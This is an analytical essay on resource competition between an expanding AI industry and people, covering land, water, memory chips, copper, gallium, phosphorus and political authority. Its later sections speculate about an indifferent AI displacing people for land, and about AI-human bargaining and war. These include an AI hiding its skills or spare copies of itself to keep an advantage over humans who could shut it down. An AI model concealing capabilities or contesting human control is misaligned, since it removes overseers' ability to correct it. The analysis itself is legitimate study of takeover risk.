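Solar panels and crops can share a field. In a German trial near Lake Constance, wheat under raised panels yielded almost a fifth less than wheat in the open one year, and slightly more in the hot, dry summer of 2018. Sheep can graze under ordinary solar farms, and some vegetables and berries do better in partial shade. But staple crops in cooler, cloudier places need most of the light they get, and frames high enough for a combine harvester make the electricity more expensive. Wind turbines leave much more room for farming, since crops grow in the open between them.

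Rooftop solar panels take up no farmland. American roofs could in principle hold enough of them to generate about 1,400 TWh a year, more than twice what the country's data centres may need in 2030. But most of those roofs belong to homes and small businesses, where installing panels is slower and more expensive than in a field. A 1-gigawatt data centre campus with 40 hectares of roof, a generous estimate, could get only about 2 per cent of its electricity from panels on that roof.

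*Moving bits instead of watts (2026)*, a model of where companies could build data centres, excludes forests, wetlands and protected areas from the land available to power stations other than wind and solar. Its more cautious assumptions also exclude cropland. In practice, landowners can allow power stations on their farmland unless a government stops them.

The larger reserve is land that people hardly use, and Bardi's treeline depends on it. Bare desert, sand and rock cover about 26 million square kilometres. At 8 hectares per megawatt, solar farms there would supply about 325 terawatts, or 16 times all the energy people use now. If data centres grew by 15 per cent a year from their present size, they would need that much after about 60 years. Packing the panels together without gaps would delay this by about nine years.

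Deserts could therefore absorb an enormous AI industry, but not one that kept growing at 15 per cent a year, which would double its demand for land in under five years. Once the deserts were full, the next doubling would need another 26 million square kilometres, more than the 16 million that all the world's cropland covers. Land for AI would go from abundant to scarce within a few years, with little warning in the decades before.

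### What counts as using water

Estimates of AI's water use differ widely, partly because they count different things. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that doesn't return to the source, usually because it evaporates. Some power stations pump river water past their hot pipes and then return it, so they withdraw a lot but consume little. Data centres use water directly on site, mainly for cooling, and indirectly at the power stations that supply their electricity. Making the data centres' chips and other equipment also takes water, but most estimates leave this out.

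The difference between withdrawal and consumption matters most on a small river. Suppose a river carries 100 million litres a day in late summer, and a town withdraws 60 million, consumes 12 per cent of it (the American average for public water supplies) and returns the rest. If a data centre then withdraws 20 million and evaporates three-quarters of it, the data centre accounts for a quarter of the withdrawals but two-thirds of the loss. The flow left for users downstream falls from 93 million litres a day to 78 million.

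*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses company disclosures to estimate how much water American data centres withdraw on site. The amount looks small compared with withdrawals for farming and the public supply, which serves homes and most data centres.

| United States | Average withdrawal, billion litres a day |
|---|---|
| Crop irrigation | about 400 |
| Power stations | about 390 |
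| Public supply | 134 |
| Data centres on site, 2024 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Data centres on site, 2030 | 0.45 to 1.5 |

The lower figure for 2030 assumes slow growth and data centres that need 10 per cent less water per unit of computing each year. The upper figure assumes fast growth and no improvement in efficiency. Without that improvement, data centres would account for 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030 and 4 to 7 per cent of the water that those systems' customers consume. The share of consumption is larger because data centres evaporate so much of the water they take.

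Indirect use is harder to estimate. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reviewed 31 studies and set out the calculation that most of them share:

water = E(w + P × g)

E is the electricity the computers use, and w is the water the data centre uses on site per kilowatt-hour of E. P is the data centre's total electricity use divided by E, and g is the water power stations use per kilowatt-hour they generate. To show how far results can diverge, Masanet combined the highest and lowest values that studies of the United States had used for 2030.

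| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| E | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| w | 0.22 litres | 2.5 litres |
| P | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| g | 1.11 litres | 7.6 litres |
| Water consumed in a year | 0.4 trillion litres | 9.7 trillion litres |

The totals differ 24-fold, mostly because of g. The main problem is hydropower, because water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam and researchers have to decide how much of it to attribute to electricity. One American source gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour when all of it is counted. The figure is 4.3 litres if researchers subtract what would have evaporated before the dam existed and divide the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and the reservoir's other purposes.

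### Figures that need correcting

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the best-known American figures, which Briefly's *Tech companies rarely reveal exactly how much water their data centers use* repeats. In 2023 data centres consumed 17 billion gallons (64 billion litres) directly and another 211 billion gallons (800 billion litres) through their electricity. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls indirect use about 12 times direct use. But 800 billion litres works out to about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At the 1.11 litres in Masanet's table, which leaves out hydropower, indirect use falls to about 195 billion litres, or three times direct use. The laboratory's update by Smith and colleagues also slightly lowers its estimates of electricity use in earlier years, which would reduce the water figure further.

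The United Nations University forecasts that supplying electricity to all data centres will use 9.3 trillion litres of water in 2030. The press release attributes all of this water to AI and compares it with the needs of 1.3 billion people, but the report projects that AI will use only about 40 per cent of the electricity, so its share would be about 3.7 trillion litres. The forecast also implies nearly 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than the highest value in Masanet's table, and the comparison with people assumes that each person needs only about 20 litres a day. Farms worldwide withdraw about 2,800 trillion litres a year, and towns and cities about 500 trillion.

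*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) lists another common figure, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres for AI worldwide, simply as "water". The researchers who first projected it, for 2027, were describing withdrawals, and expected about a tenth as much to evaporate. The familiar claim that a chatbot uses half a litre of water every 10 to 50 answers comes from estimates for GPT-3, a model from 2020. At 0.3 to 34 millilitres per query, the newer range given in the 2026 review, half a litre would cover between 15 and about 1,700 answers.

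The kind of data centre that companies are now building uses more water than a large office building. Industry representatives, citing a 2024 study from Virginia, misleadingly say that most data centres use no more. Cooley and Shimabuku compiled water withdrawals for 65 data centres, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. The median was 458,000 litres a day, 6.7 times the average for a large office building, and 91 per cent of the data centres exceeded that average. The sample leans towards big sites run by big companies, and the office figure dates from 2012, so the industry's claim may still be accurate if it includes thousands of small data centres.

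Comparisons with homes can mislead in either direction. An average American home takes in 522 litres a day for indoor use, so the median data centre in this sample withdraws as much water as about 880 homes. But homes return around 90 per cent of their water down the drain, while the data centre evaporates about three-quarters of its water, so it consumes as much as roughly 6,500 homes. Some studies divide the data centre's consumption by a home's intake, which gives about 650 homes but mixes the two measures.

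### Evaporative, closed-loop and dry cooling

Most large data centres move heat in stages. Air or liquid carries it away from the chips, a second circuit carries it out of the room, and equipment outside releases it. How much water the site uses depends mainly on the outdoor equipment.

An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air, and the part that evaporates takes heat with it. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, or two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes 1.5 litres. A 1-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would evaporate 36 million litres a day. It would withdraw more than that, because operators have to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

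A closed loop recirculates the same liquid, and companies often advertise it as a way to save water. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water circuit of a 100-megawatt data centre takes only 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But the loop only moves heat, and if the outdoor equipment is a cooling tower, the site still evaporates water. Han and colleagues describe a data centre under construction in Indiana that has secured 30 million litres of water a day for the hottest weather, even though its owner promotes its closed-loop system.

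Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid, and nothing evaporates. It works only when the liquid is sufficiently warmer than the air. Chips that accept coolant at 45°C can rely on dry cooling until the air reaches about 40°C, and in most places the air stays cooler than that nearly all year. Masanet therefore expects new AI data centres to need less water per unit of electricity. Cooley and Shimabuku, however, cite a study in which AI sites need five times the national average because their chips give off so much heat in so little space. Both could be right about different buildings. Han and colleagues found that on-site consumption at five large technology companies already ranges from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour.

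Cooling a data centre without evaporating water generally takes more electricity. In Nevada, a data centre that mostly avoids evaporative cooling used 6 to 10 per cent more electricity per unit of computing than a sister site that relies on it. For a 1-gigawatt site, an extra 8 per cent would be about 0.7 TWh a year, or $35 million at $50 a megawatt-hour. If the site had been evaporating a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, avoiding this would save 8.8 million cubic metres a year, at a cost of about $4 per cubic metre.

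That is more than most cities charge, so companies ask for city water when they can get it. It is also far more than a farmer could pay. A hectare of maize that needs 5,000 cubic metres of irrigation earns $1,955, or less than 40 cents per cubic metre, before any other costs. Data centres can therefore outbid farms for water, though above about $4 per cubic metre, switching to air cooling would be cheaper. The $35 million is about a third of 1 per cent of the $10 billion the site spends each year on computing equipment.

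A shortage of electricity can make a data centre company much keener to get water. Evaporative cooling can cut a large data centre's electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent during summer peaks, according to a company building in Louisiana. Without it, a site that couldn't draw any more power would have to switch off chips. Idling 30 per cent of them for 5 per cent of the year would waste $150 million of equipment.

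### Shortages in one place and one season

Electricity can be sent across a continent, but moving large amounts of water is expensive. Around 50,000 separate systems supply American communities, so the spare capacity of the local system matters more to a town than any national total. In California, more than half of urban suppliers report no surplus over the year.

In 2025 a developer asked for about 6 million gallons (23 million litres) of water a day for a data centre in Newton County, Georgia. About 43,000 average homes use that much indoors, which is roughly the number of homes in the county. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. Without outside funding, upgrades to meet industrial demand and other growth would raise water rates by 33 per cent over two years, compared with about 2 per cent in a normal year.

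New water supplies can take years to build. In Indiana, a development district is adding about 95 million litres a day of capacity, as part of a water and wastewater project costing more than $1 billion. The data centre's 30 million litres a day would be 32 per cent of the new supply, and the data centre may not be able to run at full capacity until the water arrives in 2031. Finding an entirely new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

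The problem in both places is mainly peak demand. A data centre that cools with air for most of the year and adds evaporation on hot days uses little water on average, but it needs that water when rivers are low and people are watering their gardens. One planned in Wisconsin would average 87,000 litres a day, not much more than a large office building, but could need 2.65 million litres on its hottest day, as much as 39 office buildings. So the industry's comparison can be accurate over a year but badly wrong for a week in July. At a data centre in Iowa, the busiest month's withdrawals were over four times the average, enough to make it the local utility's largest customer in both 2024 and 2025.

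American data centres will need between 0.9 and 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity by 2030, under Han and colleagues' conservative assumption that peak demand is 4.5 times the average. New York City supplies about 3.8 billion litres a day. Much of the new capacity would stand idle outside the hot season, so it would be costly for a small town to provide, and the need for it is easy to miss in national averages.

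Water in these places is a limiting resource for both AI companies and residents, but so far shortages have rarely kept companies away from dry regions. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has discussed restricting data centres' use at peak times, which would divide the supply by season. Utilities could also repair their pipes. About a fifth of treated water in the United States never reaches a paying customer, which is more than all the country's data centres use. However, repairs add to the supply only locally, so fixing a main in Chicago would not provide more water in Newton County.

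### What machines can do without

Data centres have several substitutes for drinking water, and some already use them. About a quarter of the water that Cooley and Shimabuku counted was recycled water, seawater or another supply unfit to drink. *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*, which Amazon Web Services funded, encourages all operators to consider treated sewage. In a dry region, however, farms or the river may depend on the same wastewater. Coastal sites can avoid this problem by pumping seawater through and returning it slightly warmer. Air is available everywhere, but cooling with it uses more electricity.

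The water used at power stations is also avoidable. Solar panels and wind turbines need almost none, so a company can save more water by changing its electricity supply than by changing its cooling. Low-carbon electricity does not always save water, however. The Mail & Guardian reports that Brazil's grid, which runs mostly on hydropower, has a carbon footprint 77 per cent below the world average but water and land footprints nearly three times the average.

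People have fewer choices. Nothing replaces drinking water, although a desalination plant can make it from seawater for about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Even at 50 litres a day, one person's supply would take less than a fifth of a kilowatt-hour, so households near a coast could rely on desalination if they had power and money. Crops need far more water, and desalinating enough to replace all the world's irrigation water would take about 9,800 TWh a year, a third of all the electricity now generated, not counting the power to pump it inland. Each cubic metre would also cost more than the maize it could grow, which is worth 40 cents. Where rivers and aquifers fail, most farmers would have to stop irrigating.

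An AI industry that stopped using fresh water would need more land. For the 1-gigawatt site, the extra electricity for dry cooling would take about 640 hectares of solar panels, while the water saved could irrigate about 1,750 hectares of maize. In a dry region, people would gain from that exchange even if the panels went on fields instead of desert. But the industry has no similar way to stop using land. As long as it runs on sunlight collected on Earth, every further gigawatt needs thousands more hectares of sunlit ground, which food crops also need.

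## Raw materials and chips

An AI industry also needs materials for its panels, batteries and computers. These contain very little of what human bodies are made of, so AI competes with people mostly for the materials that go into houses, power grids, phones and medical equipment. The clearest contest today is over memory chips, although their main ingredient, silicon, is one of the most common elements on Earth.

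### What bodies and machines contain

Six elements make up about 98.5 per cent of a human body. The table compares them with four that matter more to computers and power equipment, using rounded shares by weight.

| Element | Share of the body | Share of Earth's crust | Use in computing and power equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 65% | 46% | Glass and insulating layers |
| Carbon | 18% | 0.02% | Plastics, and refining silicon |
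| Hydrogen | 10% | 0.14% | Gas for chip-making |
| Nitrogen | 3% | 0.002% | Gas for chip-making |
| Calcium | 1.5% | 4% | Concrete |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 0.1% | Some batteries, and traces in chips |
| Silicon | Trace | 28% | Chips and solar panels |
| Aluminium | Trace | 8% | Frames and power lines |
| Copper | 0.0001% | 0.006% | Wiring |
| Gallium | Trace | 0.002% | Power converters and radio chips |

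Carbon and nitrogen are rare in rock, but plants get carbon from the air, and so do fertiliser factories with nitrogen. Machines use more materials than the table lists. A single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI, contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*.

Phosphorus is the most important element on both lists. Crops can't grow without it, and lithium iron phosphate batteries contain roughly 0.4 kilograms of it per kilowatt-hour. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If all of those batteries used this chemistry and could run at full power for four hours, they would contain at most 40,000 tonnes of phosphorus, or 0.2 per cent of the amount farmers spread on their fields each year.

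Food production and wiring both depend on sulphur. Factories use sulphuric acid to make phosphate fertiliser, and mining companies use it to dissolve copper, nickel and cobalt out of ore. Before this year's conflict, the Middle East produced a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of the seaborne trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. The conflict raised costs for fertiliser and metal producers. It also disrupted helium production in Qatar, the largest exporter, which affected chip factories and medical technology such as hospital scanners.

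Most of the overlap comes from what people build. An adult's body contains about a tenth of a gram of copper, while a typical American house contains about 200 kilograms, two million times as much. People could survive with very little copper, but they would have trouble powering their homes.

### Whether people are useful as matter

Yudkowsky's best-known remark about indifferent AI is that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. As a statement about chemistry this is true, but the quantity is tiny. Eight billion people weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms and the crust weighs about 2 × 10²²:

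4 × 10¹¹ / 2 × 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

That is one part in 50 billion. Mining companies already handle far more matter than human bodies contain. They dug up about 8 billion tonnes of critical mineral ores in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), or the weight of everyone alive every 18 days. All human bodies together contain under 600 tonnes of copper, which the world's mines produce in about a quarter of an hour. They also contain about 72 million tonnes of carbon, which coal mines produce in about five days.

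An AI in a hurry might care more about how quickly it could obtain matter than about how much there was. Machines built mainly from carbon, as living things are, could use wood more easily than carbon dioxide, because separating a kilogram of carbon from oxygen takes at least 33 megajoules. People would be a poor source, since they hold only about an eight-thousandth of the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, most of which is in plants. But machines that consumed the plants would starve people to death even if they left human bodies alone.

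The energy stored in living matter is a better argument than the atoms. Those 550 billion tonnes of carbon correspond to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter, which would release about 18 megajoules per kilogram:

1.1 × 10¹⁵ × 18 × 10⁶ = 2 × 10²² joules

On land, this averages about a week's sunlight per square metre, so the tenfold figure in the argument for a complete contest is roughly right. The value of this energy would depend on the size of the industry using it.

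| Size of the industry | Power | How long the energy in all living things would last |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use today | 20 terawatts | 32 years |
| Solar farms filling the bare deserts | 325 terawatts | 2 years |
| Waste heat at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 terawatts | 190 days |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts | 0.05 milliseconds |

Living matter would therefore be most valuable to a small industry trying to grow fast. Such an industry would also have coal, oil, gas and uranium, which by Nachtrieb and Smith's count hold about 32 times as much energy as living matter and come in much more concentrated deposits.

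Human bodies would also supply very little energy. Drying and burning an average body of 50 kilograms would release about 500 megajoules. A power station could turn that into about 46 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a little over $2 at $50 per megawatt-hour. An indifferent AI would have a reason to collect a body for its energy only if doing so cost less than that, which seems unlikely if people ran away or fought back.

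Land could supply an AI with far more energy than the living things on it. The plants and animals on an average hectare hold about 320 megawatt-hours of energy. A solar farm on the same hectare would generate that much electricity in three and a half months, and would keep running for 25 years or more. The remark about atoms is a vivid way of saying that an indifferent AI would not protect people, but it would have much stronger reasons to displace them for land and sunlight than for their atoms.

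### The memory-chip shortage

Phones, PCs and AI computers all need DRAM, the memory that holds what a processor is working on, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off. The market research firm IDC (2025) traced the present shortage to chipmakers moving production from consumer memory to more profitable kinds for data centres. One of these is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and takes roughly three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. A factory that switches to it therefore makes about three fewer gigabytes of consumer memory for each gigabyte it supplies to AI.

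Gangwar (2026) reports IDC's December forecast in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. The table combines the forecast with figures from GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The 2025 values for average price and PCs, and the 2026 value for phones, are calculated from IDC's percentages.

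| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Average price of a phone | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phones under $200 account for more than the whole decline in shipments. Between 2025 and 2027, their shipments fall by about 353 million, while shipments of more expensive phones rise by about 39 million (from 734 to 773 million). Some of this shift comes from price increases, because a phone that went from $180 to $220 has moved from the first group to the second.

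The change in the mix also exaggerates the rise in the average price of a phone, which is 50 per cent in two years. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in both years, the average for all other phones rises from about $691 to $811, or only 17 per cent. That understates how much more buyers would pay for the same model, since phones that have just crossed the $200 line lower the $811 average. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 per cent.

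Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) report in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory costs more than quadrupled in a year. If a $120 phone contains $15 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $50, a fourfold rise in memory prices adds $45 to the cost of making the cheap phone, over a third of its price, and $150 to the cost of making the expensive one, or 15 per cent of its price. Popal and colleagues also report that makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and that these shipments fell by almost 60 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

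Poorer regions lose the most. IDC forecasts that phone shipments in 2027 will fall by 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa but 4.5 per cent in Western Europe, where more buyers choose premium phones and pay in instalments. Many people in Africa and South Asia rely on a cheap phone for banking and as their only connection to the internet. Old phones will keep working for a while, so the loss will be gradual.

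Memory is a limiting resource for AI companies as well as for phone buyers. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The contest is still between groups of people, because AI companies buy the memory to serve customers who will pay more for AI than others can pay for a phone.

More memory factories may not help phone buyers quickly, because the new capacity is likely to go to AI and servers first. Similarly, a larger supply doesn't help the losing competitor in Tilman's model. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028. Phone makers could get more memory sooner if a lack of electricity or money stopped AI companies from buying it.

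These forecasts have changed a lot. In February IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, but by December it expected a 12.6 per cent fall. Counterpoint, another research firm, forecasts a 6 per cent fall. GeekRadar also cites TrendForce's forecast that prices of some older memory will start to fall in 2027, partly because phone makers are building fewer phones.

### Copper

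Competition for copper is much older, and AI accounts for only a small part of it so far. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites the IEA's estimate that new data centres will need 512,000 tonnes in 2030, or 2 per cent of world demand in 2024. UBS projects 1.55 million tonnes, about three times as much, according to *GCC Copper Demand to Rise on AI, Power Infrastructure* (2026).

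The IEA and UBS figures may differ in how much infrastructure they count. Jardim (2026), in *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*, reports the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that data centres need three to four times as much metal if the grids and power systems that supply them are included. Multiplying the IEA's figure by three or four gives 1.5 to 2 million tonnes, or 6 to 8 per cent of 2024 demand, a range that includes the UBS figure. In MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026), Ivan Bebek gives a higher estimate of 16 to 18 per cent over the next ten years, including power infrastructure. Bebek runs a copper exploration company and would benefit if investors believed his estimate.

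Power grids, electric cars and construction account for most of the growth in copper demand. The IEA calculates that existing and announced mines would fall about a quarter short of the copper needed from mines in 2035, down from the 30 per cent shortfall it projected a year earlier. New mines are slow to arrive because companies are finding fewer deposits, the ore is getting poorer and each project takes many years (Global Trade Review, *Copper market faces “major risks” at supply shortage looms*).

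The price can also fall during a long-term shortage. On 18 November 2026 copper closed at $5.66 a pound, about $12,500 a tonne, after falling 12.6 per cent that month as investors became less confident about AI. Low prices discourage investment in the mines that would prevent a later shortage.

Data centres could pay much more for copper if they had to. At about 27 tonnes per megawatt, a common estimate, the copper costs some $340,000, or 0.7 per cent of the $50 million cost of a megawatt of AI data centre. A company running power lines to villages would find it much harder to absorb the increase if the price doubled, though it could use aluminium for many of the lines. Mishra (2026), in *IEA warns copper and mineral supply shortages threaten grid expansion*, reports that planned grids need copper and equipment that are already in tight supply.

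### Gallium

Data centres could need up to 10 per cent of today's gallium supply in 2030, and China does 95 per cent of the refining, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). People also use gallium in LED lamps, phones and renewable power equipment. Geology is less of a constraint, because gallium is slightly more common in the Earth's crust than lead.

Gallium supply responds weakly to price because gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium and zinc production. Suppose a refinery sells $500 million of aluminium products and $1 million of gallium. If gallium doubles in price, the refinery earns only another 0.2 per cent, so it won't process more ore. It might add equipment to recover more gallium from the ore it already handles. Refineries recover less than 1,000 of the perhaps 20,000 tonnes of gallium in the aluminium ore they process each year.

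A gallium shortage would therefore result from a lack of refining equipment or from export restrictions, and other countries could end it within several years by building their own refining equipment. They have been slow to do this for other minerals. The IEA counts projects outside the leading producer that could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths by 2035, but the metal, alloy and magnet plants it counts there would have capacity for only about 18,000 tonnes.

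### How long ore and scrap would last

Copper makes up about 60 parts per million of the Earth's crust, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes, enough for 50 million years at the present rate of mining. Reserves, meaning the known ore that companies can mine profitably, are only about a billion tonnes, enough for some 43 years. But reserves reflect how much mining companies have planned more than how much copper exists. They stood at about 340 million tonnes in 2000 and have nearly tripled since, even though miners have dug up more than 340 million tonnes in that time.

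If data centres began by using half a million tonnes of new copper a year and their demand grew by 15 per cent a year, they would use up today's reserves in about 41 years and all the copper in the crust in about 141.

Recycling delays depletion, because copper in an old machine is still copper, whereas burning a tonne of coal destroys it as a fuel. But a growing industry needs more metal than it scraps. If equipment lasts L years and demand grows by a fraction g each year, perfect recycling supplies a share of this year's needs equal to:

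1/(1 + g)ᴸ

| Life of the equipment | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (computers) | 91% | 50% |
| 20 years (cables) | 67% | 6% |

A fast-growing AI industry would keep taking new metal from mines, or from people, however carefully it recycled. The metal would return to the market only if the industry shrank or stopped using it. Bardi expects people to live off scrap, which might work well for a declining population. Perhaps 60 kilograms of copper per person are in use now, and people could rewire smaller homes with that copper if the AI industry didn't take the scrap first.

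Rich ore is the part of the copper supply that could run out permanently. A typical ore today is about 0.6 per cent copper, a hundred times richer than ordinary rock. Getting a tonne of copper from ordinary rock would mean grinding nearly 17,000 tonnes of it. At 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock and $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for grinding alone would cost about $17,000, more than a tonne of copper sells for now, and the chemistry needed to free the metal would add to that cost.

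With very cheap energy, though, an industry could afford to do it. In Tilman's terms, an AI industry with abundant solar power would have a lower R* for copper than people do, because it could keep expanding on rock too poor for people to mine. Energy would then limit how much material it could obtain. Energy already limits the supply of silicon and aluminium, which together make up over a third of the Earth's crust but take a lot of energy to refine.

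Helium can be lost more completely than copper. It collects underground as uranium and thorium decay. Once a factory or hospital lets it escape, it mixes into the air, where its concentration is five parts per million, and eventually leaks into space. Users can capture and reuse it, and a shortage would make them more careful, but nobody can make more at a useful rate.

For people, phosphorus is the material limit most likely to last, since nothing else can do its work in a living cell. It runs off fields into rivers and the sea, where the atoms survive but are too thinly spread to collect cheaply. Today's data centres hardly affect the supply. The 325 terawatts of solar farms that could fill the bare deserts would be another matter. With 16 hours of lithium iron phosphate storage to get through the night, their batteries would hold:

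325 × 10⁹ kilowatts × 16 hours × 0.4 kilograms = 2.1 × 10¹² kilograms

The batteries would contain 2.1 billion tonnes of phosphorus, which is as much as fertiliser uses in a century and about a fifth of known reserves. An industry of that size could instead use sodium batteries that contain no phosphorus, or send power across the night side of the planet by cable, but farmers have no alternative to phosphorus.

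## Political authority over resources

If phosphorus ran short, governments would help decide whether farmers or battery makers got it. Morocco controls about two-thirds of the world's known phosphate reserves, and its government could keep them for fertiliser, ban exports or sell to the highest bidder. Many disputes over electricity and water are also about rules, such as whether PJM, a US grid operator, should count planned data centres in its demand forecasts. The decisive contest may therefore be over political authority, the accepted power to make rules that others follow, including rules about who may use other resources.

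Political authority differs from energy and land because its value comes from the other resources it controls. Using energy leaves less for others, but exercising authority doesn't use it up, so a council that limits water use in May can set a new limit in June. No organism needs authority to live, and people fed themselves for most of prehistory without governments. Authority also fails the test for a limiting resource, because giving a town more say over a full river wouldn't help anyone there to live.

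Political authority over resources is also harder to share than the resources themselves. Two populations can each eat half of a field's wheat, but if one wants to flood a valley for hydropower and the other wants to farm it, only one can have the final say.

Political authority can't create resources, and it needs them to enforce its decisions. To enforce a limit on AI's electricity use, a government needs engineers or police who can cut the power. If an autonomous industry already ran the power stations and the drones, the limit might have very little effect. Whoever has energy and chips is therefore better placed to win political authority, which may in turn decide who gets them.

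### Dividing the final say

The simplest way to divide authority is by territory, with each party making the rules on its own side of a border. Bardi's treeline would be one example. Such a border would suit land and mines but not waste heat, which warms both sides.

Governments also divide authority by subject. The 27 members of the European Union have given it sole authority over tariffs but keep their own armies and income taxes, and a court in Luxembourg decides disputes over which side has authority. People might similarly keep the final say over farmland and rivers while AI systems governed industry in orbit. Someone would still have to decide which side had authority over an orbiting solar collector that shaded a farm.

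Two powers can even rule the same place jointly. Britain and France governed the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, together from 1906 to 1980, with two police forces and separate national courts. Residents called the arrangement the Pandemonium, but the two powers never fought over it. They also set up a joint court and had the King of Spain appoint its president. It is hard to think of a similar third party that both people and a superintelligence would accept and neither could overrule.

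A party can also have secure use of a resource without authority over it. Under a 1920 treaty, Norway governs the Arctic islands of Svalbard, but citizens of the other signatories may fish, hunt and mine there on equal terms. Russians have dug coal there for decades under Norwegian law. This arrangement is the closest precedent for giving AI systems property without the power to govern.

Bengal is a more worrying precedent because it shows that a division of authority can remain formally in place long after one side has become much stronger. In 1717 the Mughal emperor gave the English East India Company the right to trade there without paying customs duties. The Company raised an army, defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757, and in 1765 obtained the right to collect the province's taxes. It then had the revenue without a duty to govern, while the ruler kept formal responsibility for police and criminal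 justice but had little money to carry it out. The Company went on collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions.

### Why rivals may fight over something they could divide

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a division that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both are better off with any division that gives each more than $30.

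The weaker side may get little from such a bargain. Suppose an AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning 100 units of resources, and would lose 2 units by fighting. It would expect to gain 93 units from a fight, so it will leave people at most 7.

If people need 10 units to live, there may be no bargain. Fearon assumes that each side would rather have half the prize for certain than toss a coin for all of it. But people would die on 7 units, the AI's best offer, whereas fighting gives them a one in twenty chance of surviving. In Tilman's terms, the offer is below the human R*. Both sides would therefore choose to fight, although there is enough to keep people alive ten times over. A bargain would become possible if people found a way to live on 6 units, or if they raised the AI's cost of fighting to 6, in which case it would concede up to 11.

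Fearon gives three reasons why rivals might fight even when a mutually acceptable division exists. The one he finds least convincing is that the prize may be indivisible, like the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and Mafia bosses have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid wars between families. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* similarly list shared control and side payments as remedies. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that apparently indivisible prizes involve a problem of trust. Rivals for a throne could toss a coin, for example, but the loser might then fight anyway. Likewise, an AI could pay people for the final say over a river, or people could pay the AI, if each believed that the other would respect the result.

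Rivals may also hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing the plans that gave it a chance of winning. An AI might similarly hide its skills or spare copies of itself, and people might hide the ways they could shut it down, because each would lose an advantage by revealing them.

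The third problem is that one side may later want to break its promises. Suppose controlling some resource for a year is worth 1, and each later year is worth 5 per cent less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 20. An AI's chance of winning a war is 10 per cent this year and 60 per cent from next year on. A war reduces each side's payoff by 4.

| Choice | Value to people |
|---|---|
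| Fight now | 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 |
| Keep 80 per cent for ever | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Keep everything this year, then accept what the stronger AI offers | 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 |

The permanent 80 per cent share is better than war for both sides. But from next year people could expect only 0.4 × 20 − 4 = 4 from fighting, so the AI would have no reason to leave them more than that. If people foresee this, they attack now. As Fearon points out, the declining side in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an attack. The AI could avoid the war by limiting its own growth, for example by leaving chip factories under human control, provided people could check that it had.

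Conceding a resource can strengthen the other side in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to give up a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. A power station or chip factory gives whoever gets it the same kind of advantage. Wheat fields are safer for an AI to concede, since wheat does little to help people win a war.

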